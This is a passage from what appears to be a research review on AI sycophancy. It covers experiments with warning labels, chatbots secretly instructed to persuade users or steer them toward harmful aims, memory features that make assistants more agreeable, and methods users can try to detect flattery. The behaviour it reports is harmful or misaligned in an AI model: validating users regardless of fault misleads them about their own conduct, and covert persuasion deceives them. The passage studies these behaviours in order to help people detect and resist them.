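Before collecting the data, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. With an effect that size, if one person who saw the warning and one who didn't were picked at random, the one who saw it would feel less in the right about 54% of the time. They planned to conclude that a warning had no meaningful effect only if the whole confidence interval was below a 0.15 improvement.

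For willingness to repair, the warning that mentioned harms clearly passes this test because its interval ends at 0.09. The simpler warning doesn't, because its interval reaches 0.17. For feeling in the right, where a lower score is an improvement, the intervals for the two warnings extend to −0.19 and −0.20. The experiment therefore rules out large benefits, but not a small one that the researchers would have considered meaningful.

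The title is too strong. The harms warning's estimated effect on feeling in the right (−0.09) is almost as large as its effect on perceived objectivity (−0.11). Only the second is statistically distinguishable from zero, but that doesn't show that the two effects differ. The evidence for a gap between perception and influence is stronger for trust in the chatbot's morals, where the effects were larger, and for willingness to repair, where the harms warning had almost no effect.

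Every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot, so we also can't tell whether the warnings improved detection. The same banner might have lowered ratings of a non-sycophantic chatbot just as much, which would be a change in response bias with no gain in sensitivity. Without this comparison, we also can't tell how much the sycophancy influenced participants or what share of that influence a warning removed.

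The warnings may still help by discouraging people from asking the chatbot about later quarrels, which would prevent it from influencing how they handle them. People who saw the warnings said they were less likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions, but it is unknown whether they would have stayed away.

### Inoculation and lessons about AI

Marvel and Ju (2026) treated the problem as one of inoculation, in which researchers teach people about a manipulative technique in advance, often with a harmless example, so that they recognise and resist it later. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* cites their work as evidence that warning labels don't stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

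General lessons about AI may not be enough either. Puppart and Aru (2025) gave secondary-school students a short text about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, then had them solve maths puzzles with its suggestions, some of which were wrong. The text didn't reduce students' reliance on the wrong suggestions, but it made them ignore correct ones more often. They became more suspicious without getting better at telling good answers from bad. The study had only a few dozen students, and it tested ordinary errors rather than attempts to please the user.

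### Warnings that did reduce influence

Three studies from 2026 found that warnings substantially reduced a chatbot's influence when it was trying to persuade people, so a general tendency to ignore warnings about chatbots doesn't explain the results above.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model instructed to change their minds. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's starting position, or in a randomly chosen direction if that position was near the middle of the scale.

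Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information", that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Across the two experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%).

In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the model had been told to argue. This specific warning reduced attitude change by 3.5 points on a 100-point scale, barely more than the general warning's 3.2. The warnings did not significantly lower people's trust in generative AI as a whole, which fell by 0.8 points on a similar scale. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people from persuasion without making them distrust AI in general. But they didn't test it with a model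 that gave balanced information, so we don't know whether warned users would have discounted that too.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom chat with a model that used facts and evidence to argue for a policy while hiding its aim. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

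Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the full disclosure. The AI label added little information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People who read the disclosed instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They also kept talking slightly longer than the unlabelled group, so the disclosure didn't work by cutting the conversation short.

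The largest reduction came from warnings during the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a model that was secretly steering them toward something harmful. For some of them, the interface named the manipulative tactics in the model's messages, highlighted the relevant wording and explained what hidden aim it might serve. Flattery was one of the 17 tactics the researchers listed. People who saw these warnings moved 78% less toward the model's aim than those who didn't, and they thought worse of the model and its advice.

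### Do warnings fail only against sycophancy?

| Experiment | What the assistant did | What people learned | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* | Took the user's side in a quarrel | It may agree with you when you are wrong | −0.08 on feeling in the right, not clearly different from zero |
| Orchinik and Rand | Usually argued against the user's political view | AI can persuade and select facts | Cut by 48% |
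| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Argued for a policy | This chatbot's instructions | Cut by about half |
| Smith and colleagues | Steered the user toward a hidden aim | Its tactics and aims, message by message | Cut by 78% |

The contrast between the 48% cut and the effect of −0.08 is smaller than the last column suggests, because the results are in different units and the 48% applies to modest attitude changes. The standard errors that Orchinik and Rand report imply that their general warning had an effect of roughly 0.15 standard deviations in each experiment, after allowing for people's first answers. The banner experiment can't rule out an effect of that size on how much people felt they were in the right.

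Orchinik and Rand were also more able to detect a small effect because they asked for people's opinions both before and after the conversation, which removes much of the variation between people. In the banner experiment, people said how right they felt only afterwards, when their answers also reflected how badly each of them had behaved. The full disclosure in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had an effect of about 0.25, and the banner experiment does rule out an effect that large for both sycophancy warnings.

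Some of the difference is probably real, then, and a likely reason is that the tasks differ. When a chatbot argues against a user's view, the user can resist by returning to their original opinion, which is easy to remember if it is something like whether they supported the death penalty. A sycophantic chatbot makes the user surer of an opinion they already hold. To undo this, they would have to remember how sure they were before the conversation, which few people keep track of. They also have less reason to try, since the chatbot has told them that they behaved well.

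Politics as a topic doesn't explain the difference, because Marvel and Ju's null result also comes from political discussions. It is also uncertain whether warnings work only against unwelcome arguments, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the effect of their disclosure depended on whether people already supported the policy. Earlier research on persuasion doesn't settle this. Frantzi and colleagues mention one study in which people were more vulnerable to deceptive tactics when a message contradicted their beliefs, and another in which a chatbot persuaded users more when it shared their values.

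The warnings also differed in wording. The literacy warning told people that a model may select facts, while the sycophancy banners mentioned only agreement and validation. In Rathje and colleagues' political conversations, the one-sided facts changed people's opinions, and the validation mostly made the chat pleasant. A user who heeds the banner by ignoring the chatbot's approval may therefore still accept its selection of facts. None of these experiments compared the two wordings on the same sycophantic chatbot, which would test this.

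A warning may also need to give users new information. When Smith and colleagues interviewed people while designing their interface, people had little interest in the disclosures if they could already see that the model was pushing them. Many users know that chatbots tend to agree with people. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, those who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI responded to an ordinary chatbot like everyone else. Few users would guess that a chatbot had been secretly instructed to change their minds. Still, the sycophancy banners must have given people some new information, because they lowered people's trust.

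### Why suspicion may not change the judgment

In the banner experiment, no warning detectably changed how much people felt the chatbot understood, validated and cared about them. The researchers suggest that warnings affect what people think of a chatbot when they reflect on it, while sycophancy may work through these feelings. This resembles Chan and Sengupta's account, but the experiment doesn't test it because people had time to think about every question. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, most people preferred the sycophantic version because it made them feel most understood.

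It is less clear whether feeling understood changes users' judgment. In Frantzi and colleagues' study of spoken conversations, sycophancy was associated with a much stronger sense of alignment but had no detectable relation to changes of opinion. A quarrel may differ from a debate about feminism because the user is asking about their own conduct, and "you were right to be hurt" both comforts them and tells them they were right. To test this, researchers would need a chatbot that makes people feel equally understood without clearing them of blame.

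Users may accept that sycophantic chatbots mislead people in general but assume that they themselves are an exception, much as Pronin's students did with other biases. Users who are sure they are right can easily dismiss a banner that says the chatbot "may" validate someone who is wrong. But Orchinik and Rand found that a general warning reduced persuasion about as much as one describing the specific model people were talking to. A warning evidently doesn't have to be specific to work, at least when the chatbot is arguing for something.

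A user who takes the warning seriously still has to decide how much to discount the chatbot's agreement. The tenant who was 70% sure about the deposit should be 78% sure after the assistant agrees, if there is an even chance that it is a sycophant. That figure rises to 87% if the tenant reads the warning as a 10% chance of sycophancy, and falls to 71% if they read it as a 90% chance. The wording "may agree with you" is compatible with both readings, so the tenant can't tell from it how far to correct.

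The informed users in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* represented people reached by journalism, a public campaign or a mandatory warning. They had 100 rounds to estimate that chance, whereas people in a single eight-turn conversation have far less evidence. The coin-jar experiment suggests that people in that position would correct too little, and Puppart and Aru's study of students shows that they can also correct in the wrong places.

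This explanation fits the persuasion experiments fairly well, because a chatbot's effect generally fell more when people were told more about what it was trying to do. Orchinik and Rand's specific warning is an exception. It named the direction of the bias but worked no better than the general warning, perhaps because the chatbot's arguments soon made that direction obvious.

The banner study also suggests that a warning can create a false sense of security, making people feel they understand how the system works and so rely on it more. It cites Puppart and Aru, but their lesson only failed to reduce reliance, which is weaker evidence than an increase would be. In the banner experiment itself, participants' sense of being in the right fell slightly under all three banners, so there was no sign that the warnings backfired.

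### Disclosure laws

Lawmakers have mostly required the plain AI label, which had no effect in either experiment that tested it. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, makes operators of companion chatbots tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Users whom the operator knows to be minors must also get a reminder at least every three hours. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires similar reminders for users of AI companions. Another New York measure, Senate Bill S9051B, targets companion features considered unsafe for minors. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

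These rules may have other uses, such as protecting someone who mistakes a companion for a person. The experiments tested adults who knew what they were talking to, so they provide little evidence about children. But neither experiment gives any reason to expect an AI label to protect users from sycophancy.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would rather have regulators require disclosure of a system's goals, similar to EU rules that make political advertisers name their sponsors and explain their targeting. That suits a campaign chatbot, because its operator can publish its instructions. But an ordinary assistant may be sycophantic because of its training, without any instruction to flatter. Its developer could disclose only how often the assistant flatters users and on which subjects.

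## Does the ability to detect it fade with repeated use?

Most experiments on sycophancy last a single session, but many people use the same assistant for months. In that time they could learn to recognise its habits, or they could stop paying attention to them.

The ability to detect sycophancy fades if a person's sensitivity (d′) falls over repeated sessions. Trusting or liking the assistant more doesn't count as fading, and neither does flagging fewer sycophantic answers, because people also do that when they become more lenient. If Ben, the imaginary user from the scoring example, repeats the test after three months and flags only 40 of the 100 sycophantic answers, he may have become less sensitive or just more lenient.

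| | Sycophantic answers flagged (of 100) | Straight answers flagged (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Later, if he is only more lenient | 40 | 9 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Later, if his sensitivity has fallen | 40 | 20 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Either way, Ben misses 20 more sycophantic answers than before. Only his judgments of the straight answers show whether he has become worse at telling the two kinds apart. In daily life, he could also miss more sycophantic answers because his assistant gives more of them, even if he judges answers the same way as before.

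No published study appears to have measured users' ability to detect sycophancy (d′) over repeated sessions. Naveed and Fain ran short experiments and name longer interactions as a subject for future research.

### Three weeks with the same chatbot

The closest evidence is the longest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which followed 1,364 adults in the United States in early 2026. The researchers assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics built around doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do some harm.

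All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o. For the neutral one, the researchers had the model write an ordinary reply and then remove any validating language. None of the chatbots kept any memory between conversations, so any trend over the three weeks probably came from the users.

People felt slightly more understood as the weeks passed, with both the sycophantic chatbot and the neutral one. Ratings of the sycophantic chatbot started higher and rose faster. Nothing else the researchers measured after each session increased. People's mood after the conversation and their certainty about their own perspective stayed flat or fell slightly, and certainty was no higher with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one.

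By the end, people were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the sycophantic chatbot as to close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between chatbot and friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than with the neutral chatbot. This difference appeared early and persisted, so it doesn't seem to come from a gradual loss of judgment. The researchers estimate that feeling understood accounted for 59% of the difference, while greater certainty didn't explain it.

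People's certainty didn't rise over the sessions, which is slight evidence that their ability to see through the chatbot's support wasn't fading. If it had been, they might have taken more of its endorsements at face value and become more certain. But people could discuss a different problem each time, and they may have accepted the chatbot's support as readily in the first session as in the last.

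In the final survey, participants' ratings of how much their chatbot validated and challenged them still matched how the researchers had designed the chatbots. So after a dozen conversations, people with the sycophantic chatbot still noticed its validation.

The researchers collected these ratings only once, so the ratings can't show whether detection weakened over time. A large difference in the first week could have shrunk by the third. The ratings also don't show whether people thought the validation was deserved.

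### Going back to the agreeable one

Repeated use also depends on which assistant people go back to. In another experiment from the same work, 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it for three turns each with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, in random order and without labels. Afterwards, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot as the one they would most like to continue with, compared with the third expected by chance.

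People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chatbot understood them best. Compared with those who chose the challenging chatbot, they were also more likely to say theirs was the easiest to talk to, but less likely to say it gave the most objective advice. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

This suggests that many people chose the sycophantic chatbot without thinking it was especially impartial. It is some evidence against the idea that users always mistake agreement for objectivity, as people in Rathje and colleagues' political conversations seemed to. But someone can leave objectivity out of their reasons for choosing a chatbot without thinking it was biased. The researchers could have turned their study into a test of detection by also asking people which of the three chatbots would have taken their side whatever they had done.

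A person can also notice sycophancy and stop minding it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* collects remarks from earlier studies in which some users became more sceptical after noticing sycophancy and others accepted it. One user said that the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". If long-term users come to feel this way, they will complain less even though they can still detect sycophancy as well as before.

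### When it is the assistant that changes

Many assistants in everyday use retain information about their users, which may come from a long conversation or from a short profile stored for later chats. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects an assistant's agreement with the user in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. Thirty-eight students in the United States used a chatbot for their ordinary questions for about two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each.

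The researchers then gave five models ten stories adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The forum's readers had blamed the poster in every story. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no background, with a student's whole conversation history, and with a memory profile the researchers had distilled from that history.

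| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with conversation history (percentage points) | Change with memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini's rate therefore rose from 30% to roughly 75%. If Ben caught 60% of its sycophantic replies throughout, he would miss 12 in every 100 replies to such stories without a profile and 30 with one. His misses would more than double even though his sensitivity stayed the same. What he had learned about the assistant in his first week would also be out of date, and he might see nothing on the screen to indicate this.

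Jain and colleagues suspect that the information in the profiles had less effect than the accompanying instruction to personalise the reply. Three of the models also became more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points, when given a similar amount of unrelated conversation that revealed nothing about the user. Jain suggests in MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

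The experiment included only 38 students, and commercial memory features may work differently from the profiles it used. The models date from 2025, and the newest, GPT-5.1, showed no significant change. The results show that memory can make an assistant more sycophantic, but not how often it does so in current products.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three memory systems with five families of models, using artificial conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morals. Sycophancy was up to 40% higher with a memory system than when the model could read the original conversation. The main cause seemed to be the step that condenses a conversation into short notes. Suppose a user says that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant corrects them. If the system saves only the user's belief, the assistant will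 later find the mistake in its notes without the correction. Three simple changes to a memory system substantially reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts.

An assistant can also shift toward the user within a single conversation. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that when models faced ten turns of argument for the user's side of a debate, they became increasingly likely to adopt it. Objections that drew heavily on the user's own language and experience moved the models more than generic ones did. In a separate set of conversations, the models drifted toward what the user wanted at that moment and away from the user's long-term goal.

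Users may also suspect that newer versions are more sycophantic. One ChatGPT user in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* complained that versions released after May had become overly agreeable. Individual updates can be more sycophantic, as the one OpenAI withdrew was. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared models by their flattery and agreement and found no substantial trend toward more of either over time. A user who finds their assistant more agreeable than it was a year ago may be right about that assistant, which remembers them, even if models in general haven't become more agreeable.

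It is unclear whether people notice such a shift. Jain and colleagues showed the students in their study pairs of political explanations, one written with their conversation history and one without, and asked how closely each matched their views. The students rated the two differently in 48% of pairs. Some of those differences may be ordinary variation between replies, since the history didn't make explanations match students' views more closely on average. It did so only to the extent that the model had correctly inferred their politics. In normal use, people also can't make this comparison, because they don't see a version written without their history.

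### When it is the user who stops checking

Psychologists who study pilots and other operators use the term automation complacency for monitoring a machine less closely because it usually works. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. People missed more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They were much better at catching failures when monitoring the engines was their only job.

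In its review of the research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that complacency leads to. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem that the machine didn't point out. Sycophancy can lead to similar errors. A user who opens a café because the assistant wrongly praised the plan has made an error of commission. A user may make an error of omission if the assistant polishes their resignation letter without raising any concerns.

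Assistants may encourage complacency more than older machines did. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that assistants explain themselves fluently, which makes them more credible, and use the same confident voice on every subject. It also cites research in which people were especially likely to skip checking when they had a lot on their minds. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) mentions a study in which people answering medical questions checked facts much less when they had access to an AI, and did worse. In another study it describes, people researching products with an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer.

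These studies compare people with and without an AI. They show that people check less when they have one, but not that their checking declines over months. Most of the studies also concern plain errors, which are easier to check than a judgment about who is right in a quarrel.

It makes sense for users to check an assistant less often if it has been right in nearly every case they checked. But the habit becomes risky when they carry it over from spreadsheet work to marriage advice.

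Someone who stops looking for sycophancy may still be able to detect it. Suppose Ben now reads only half the replies he gets critically. He will flag 30 of 100 sycophantic answers and 10 of 100 straight ones, which lowers his measured sensitivity (d′) from 1.10 to 0.76. If a researcher asked him to judge every reply, he would score 1.10 again. A user who never checked replies had low sensitivity from the beginning, so it has less room to fall.

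### What experience can teach

Whether practice improves judgment depends largely on the feedback that comes with it. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind if feedback is prompt and accurate, and wicked if it is late, missing or misleading. One of his examples was a physician in early twentieth-century New York who felt hospital patients' tongues to predict which of them would develop typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease with his hands, so experience made him more confident in a skill he didn't have.

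Advice about a quarrel can mislead in a similar way. If an assistant tells a user that their sister is being unreasonable, the user may send her a cold message, and her cold reply then seems to prove the assistant right. More often, users get no feedback at all. A user who skips a wedding on the assistant's advice won't find out how the day would have gone. Users also learn little about their false alarms. Someone who dismisses deserved praise for a short story and never submits the story won't hear what an editor would have said.

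Programming gives better feedback because faulty code fails, but people can still misread it, as Bo and colleagues' students did when they blamed their own questions. Even prompt, accurate feedback isn't always enough. Players of Schulz and colleagues' alien-planet game received it but learned only part of a news station's slant.

A user could in principle learn without outside feedback by tracking how often the assistant agrees, as the rational user did over five separate questions. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, some experienced users described doing something similar, testing ChatGPT on things they already knew, such as the quality of their own writing. This shows that experience can teach people to look for sycophancy, but these users had posted about it online, so they were probably unusually interested in the subject, and nobody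 scored their judgments for accuracy.

There is little sign that frequent users detect sycophancy better than occasional users. Frequent chatbot use didn't predict which of Bo and colleagues' 24 students noticed it. In one of the shorter experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, with 391 people, how often people used AI made no detectable difference to how they rated the support they received. But those ratings didn't measure detection, so frequent users might have recognised the sycophancy and enjoyed it anyway.

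An older result suggests the opposite. *Experience as a moderator of the media equation* (Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, 2004) followed up an experiment by Fogg and Nass by testing flattery from a computer on people with different amounts of computer experience, and found an effect only on experienced users. The "media equation" is the idea that people respond to computers socially, much as they do to other people. Most of the computer users the researchers informally asked thought experienced users would be less likely to respond this way, because they know that a computer is only a tool.

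*The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) summarises the finding that flattery put experienced users in a better mood and made them judge the computer's performance more favourably. These users also tended to believe that the computer was telling the truth.

Johnson and Gardner's explanation is mindlessness, or acting on autopilot in response to a few familiar cues. People pay less conscious attention to a task they have done many times, so an experienced user may react to an assistant's compliment as they would to one from a person, without considering its source. This resembles complacency, except that the user stops paying attention to who is speaking rather than neglecting to check facts.

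Experienced users can also be more critical of a computer. In the 2007 experiment, 60 students worked alone, in a team of people, or in a team that included a computer. Experienced users with a computer on their team rated its information lower than other experienced users did, and said that it influenced them less. Inexperienced users didn't react this way. Experience seems to have made people respond more socially to the computer, which could mean liking its flattery more or judging it more harshly as a teammate.

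Neither experiment followed anyone over time. People who had used computers a lot by 2004 may have differed from novices in many other ways, and general experience with computers isn't the same as months of using one conversational assistant. Johnson and Gardner say there is very little evidence for a link between experience and social responses to computers. The finding is still a good reason not to assume that familiarity protects people.

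### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether detection fades, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly and separate changes in the assistant from changes in the user. They could recruit 1,600 people who seldom use assistants and randomly assign them to four groups for three months. One group would use an assistant without memory, and another would use the same assistant with memory. A third would use the assistant without memory but learn at the end of each week which of its replies had been sycophantic. The fourth would use no assistant.

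At the start and after each month, everyone would judge 40 unfamiliar replies, half sycophantic and half straight, and say how sure they were. The researchers would label the replies in advance with the counterfactual test and rotate the sets among participants, so that a difficult set in the last month wouldn't look like a decline in ability. The group without an assistant would show how much people improve just from taking the test.

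Being tested puts people on their guard, so a test could miss complacency. The assistant's interface would also need a button for flagging a slanted reply at any time. The researchers could label a sample of each person's real conversations with the same test. Comparing how often people flagged sycophantic and straight replies would then give d′, a measure of how well they tell the two apart, without prompting. The labels would also show how often the assistant had been sycophantic.

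| What has changed | d′ on the monthly test | Unprompted d′ | Rate of sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user has lost the ability to detect sycophancy | Falls | Falls | Steady |
| The user still has the ability but has stopped looking | Steady | Falls | Steady |
| The user has become more lenient | Steady, while c rises | Steady, while c rises | Steady |
| The assistant has become more sycophantic | Steady | Steady, but with more misses | Rises |

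More than one of these could happen at once, especially in the group whose assistant has a memory. The researchers could examine the memory's effect further by swapping in a very different person's profile, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) does. This would show whether the assistant becomes more agreeable because of what it knows about the user or because it has any profile at all.

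Researchers could also record how people work. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people who relied too much on a model that gave them false information kept returning to its replies throughout the task. Those who relied on it less tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had checked a reply. A shift from the second pattern to the first would be an early sign of complacency.

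Forty replies are too few to measure one person's d′ precisely, since the standard error of Ben's would be about 0.4. But with 400 people in each group, the experiment could probably detect a difference of about 0.15 between two groups' average changes in d′, assuming that individuals' true changes vary by around half a point.

A cheaper first study would repeat the three-week experiment and add the eight-item scale from Rehani and colleagues after every session. Readers' scores differed by 2.32 standard deviations between chatbots with high and low sycophancy, so even a modest decline over 12 sessions should be visible. If scores for the sycophantic chatbot fell while scores for the neutral one held steady, people would be getting worse at telling the two apart, or at least at noticing agreement. If both fell, people would more likely be getting used to chatbots in general.

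## What can users and interfaces do to make it visible?

A single answer doesn't show what the assistant would have told the other person in a quarrel, or which objections it left out. Users can find out some of this by asking again in a different way, and an interface could ask again for them. Comparing the answers gives people evidence about the answer in front of them, which a general warning banner can't do. Unlike an automatic flag, it also doesn't rely on a model to recognise sycophancy.

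### How ChatGPT users check

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Kazi Noshin, Syed Ishtiaque Ahmed and Sharifa Sultana studied the checks people use on their own. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members.

Some users sent the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had given praise. Others noticed that ChatGPT gave contradictory answers when they reworded a question, and a few tested it by pretending to be someone else. Several had learned to word their prompts without revealing what they hoped to hear. One suggested asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of saying that you felt unwell after eating one and asking whether they might be an allergen. The suggested question is more neutral, but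 it leaves out the symptom, which a doctor would want to know about.

Asking a second platform the same question is a weaker check than it seems. If the second answer is more critical, the first platform may have been flattering the user, or the second may be harsher in general. If both agree with the user, it may be because both heard the same one-sided story. All four consumer websites that Klem and Peters tested told users what they wanted to hear at least some of the time. Rewording the question on one platform tests more directly whether the answer depends on the user.

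The posts show which checks people have thought of, but not how common or accurate those checks are. People who post about sycophancy have usually noticed it already. The 54,014 users in the dataset can't all be counted as having detected sycophancy, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "letter" and "press". Noshin and colleagues estimated how common each theme was by counting words. By that rough measure, about 8% of discussions concerned custom instructions to reduce sycophancy, and positive feelings about sycophancy (10%) were about as common as negative ones (9%).

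### Telling the story from both sides

Suppose Hana cancels a weekend away with her friend Iris two days before the trip because of work. Iris asks her to pay half the nonrefundable cost of the cottage, and Hana refuses. To find out whether an assistant would take her side whoever was at fault, Hana can write two first-person accounts with the same facts, one as herself and one as Iris, and end both by asking who is more in the wrong.

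She should put each account into a new conversation with memory switched off. Otherwise the assistant may identify her, and Jain and colleagues found that background from earlier conversations can itself make a model more agreeable.

| When Hana tells it | When Iris tells it | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Favours Hana | Favours Iris | The verdict follows whoever is asking, as it would if the assistant were sycophantic |
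| Favours Hana | Favours Hana | The verdict doesn't depend on who is asking, and it supports Hana |
| Favours Iris | Favours Iris | The verdict doesn't depend on who is asking, and Hana should take it seriously |
| Favours Iris | Favours Hana | The verdict goes against whoever is asking, so the assistant may be overcorrecting |

The two consistent results don't prove the verdict is right. The assistant could have the same mistaken idea about what friends owe each other in both conversations. It could also favour Hana twice because she wrote both accounts and chose the facts. The first result can also mislead if the accounts differ in more than their narrator, as many of the retold stories in the ELEPHANT benchmark did. Hana can reduce this risk by describing both friends in the third person and changing only the opinion she adds at the end. *SWAY* (2026) uses this approach to test models,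 attaching opposite views to the same quarrel.

A writer can check feedback in the same way, by presenting a draft once as their own and once as a stranger's. They should compare the faults the assistant names, not its tone, because it is reasonable to be gentler with an author. Politeness doesn't justify pointing out a hole in the plot only when the story is presented as a stranger's.

One pair of answers isn't enough, because a model's answers can vary from one run to the next. Suppose the quarrel is evenly balanced and the assistant ignores who is asking, but picks each friend half the time. By chance, it will favour Hana in Hana's account and Iris in Iris's 25% of the time. If Hana instead runs each account five times, and calls the assistant sycophantic only if it favours the narrator at least four times for each account, the false-alarm rate falls to about 3.5%.

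The stricter test still catches most strongly sycophantic assistants. One that favours the narrator 90% of the time fails 81% of single-pair checks and 84% of five-run checks. Hana's sensitivity (d′) therefore rises from about 1.6 to 2.8. But an assistant that favours the narrator only 70% of the time fails just 28% of five-run checks, so passing doesn't show that an assistant is free of sycophancy.

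Average rates can be much steadier than individual verdicts. When Klem and Peters repeated their test of ChatGPT's website three times, it cleared both sides in 45.0%, 44.9% and 43.9% of conflicts. Each figure covers 1,000 conflicts and could stay the same even if many individual verdicts changed. Hana has only one conflict, so she still needs the extra runs.

Ten conversations are a lot of work for a dispute about a cottage, though perhaps not for a decision to leave a job. No experiment seems to have tested whether people who use this check detect sycophancy better than people who don't.

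### Asking instead of telling

Users can also keep their opinion out of the prompt. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements. Some just asserted the claim or its opposite. Others began with "I believe", "I am convinced", "The user believes" or "The user is convinced".

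GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 440 prompts ten times. Two models graded the replies from 0 to 15 on excessive agreement, flattery and three similar traits. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the scale.

Sycophancy also rose as prompts expressed more certainty. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, where higher numbers mean more sycophancy, plain statements scored −0.14, beliefs 0.72 and convictions 0.82. Most of the increase came between plain statements and beliefs, so telling the assistant that someone holds a view seems to matter more than how firmly they hold it. First-person prompts (0.88) produced somewhat more sycophancy than prompts about "the user" (0.66).

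Dubois and colleagues then tried several ways of treating statements before the model answered them. The last column of the table shows their estimates converted to changes in the odds that a reply scores above any given level.

| What happened to the statement | Estimate | Change in the odds of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1.13 | |
| The model received an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | −46% |
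| The model rewrote the statement as a question, then answered | 0.16 | −62% |
| A separate model rewrote it, and the answering model received only the question | −0.55 | −81% |

Turning statements into questions worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic, which in turn worked better than changing "I believe" to "the user believes".

These results come from single exchanges with artificial prompts, and most replies were only mildly sycophantic (the median score was 1 out of 15). The scoring may also account for part of the gap between questions and statements, since a reply can't be scored as following a preference the user hasn't stated.

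Two later studies suggest that hiding the preference matters more than phrasing the prompt as a question. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models for yes-or-no answers about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. Stating a choice before the question, as in "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", raised agreement in 105 of the models and by 24 points on average overall. Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Sweet Talkers*, tested two models on 2,400 requests for relationship advice. Whether the prompt presupposed that the user was right mattered more than its grammatical form, which alone made no systematic difference.

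Parikh's results also complicate the link between certainty and agreement. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than "Luna is the better choice, right?" in nearly every model, by 27 points on average in the main version of the test. This is partly because "maybe" is easier to agree with, but the gap persisted in a version that made this less likely. A user who sounds unsure may therefore get more agreement than one who openly seeks it.

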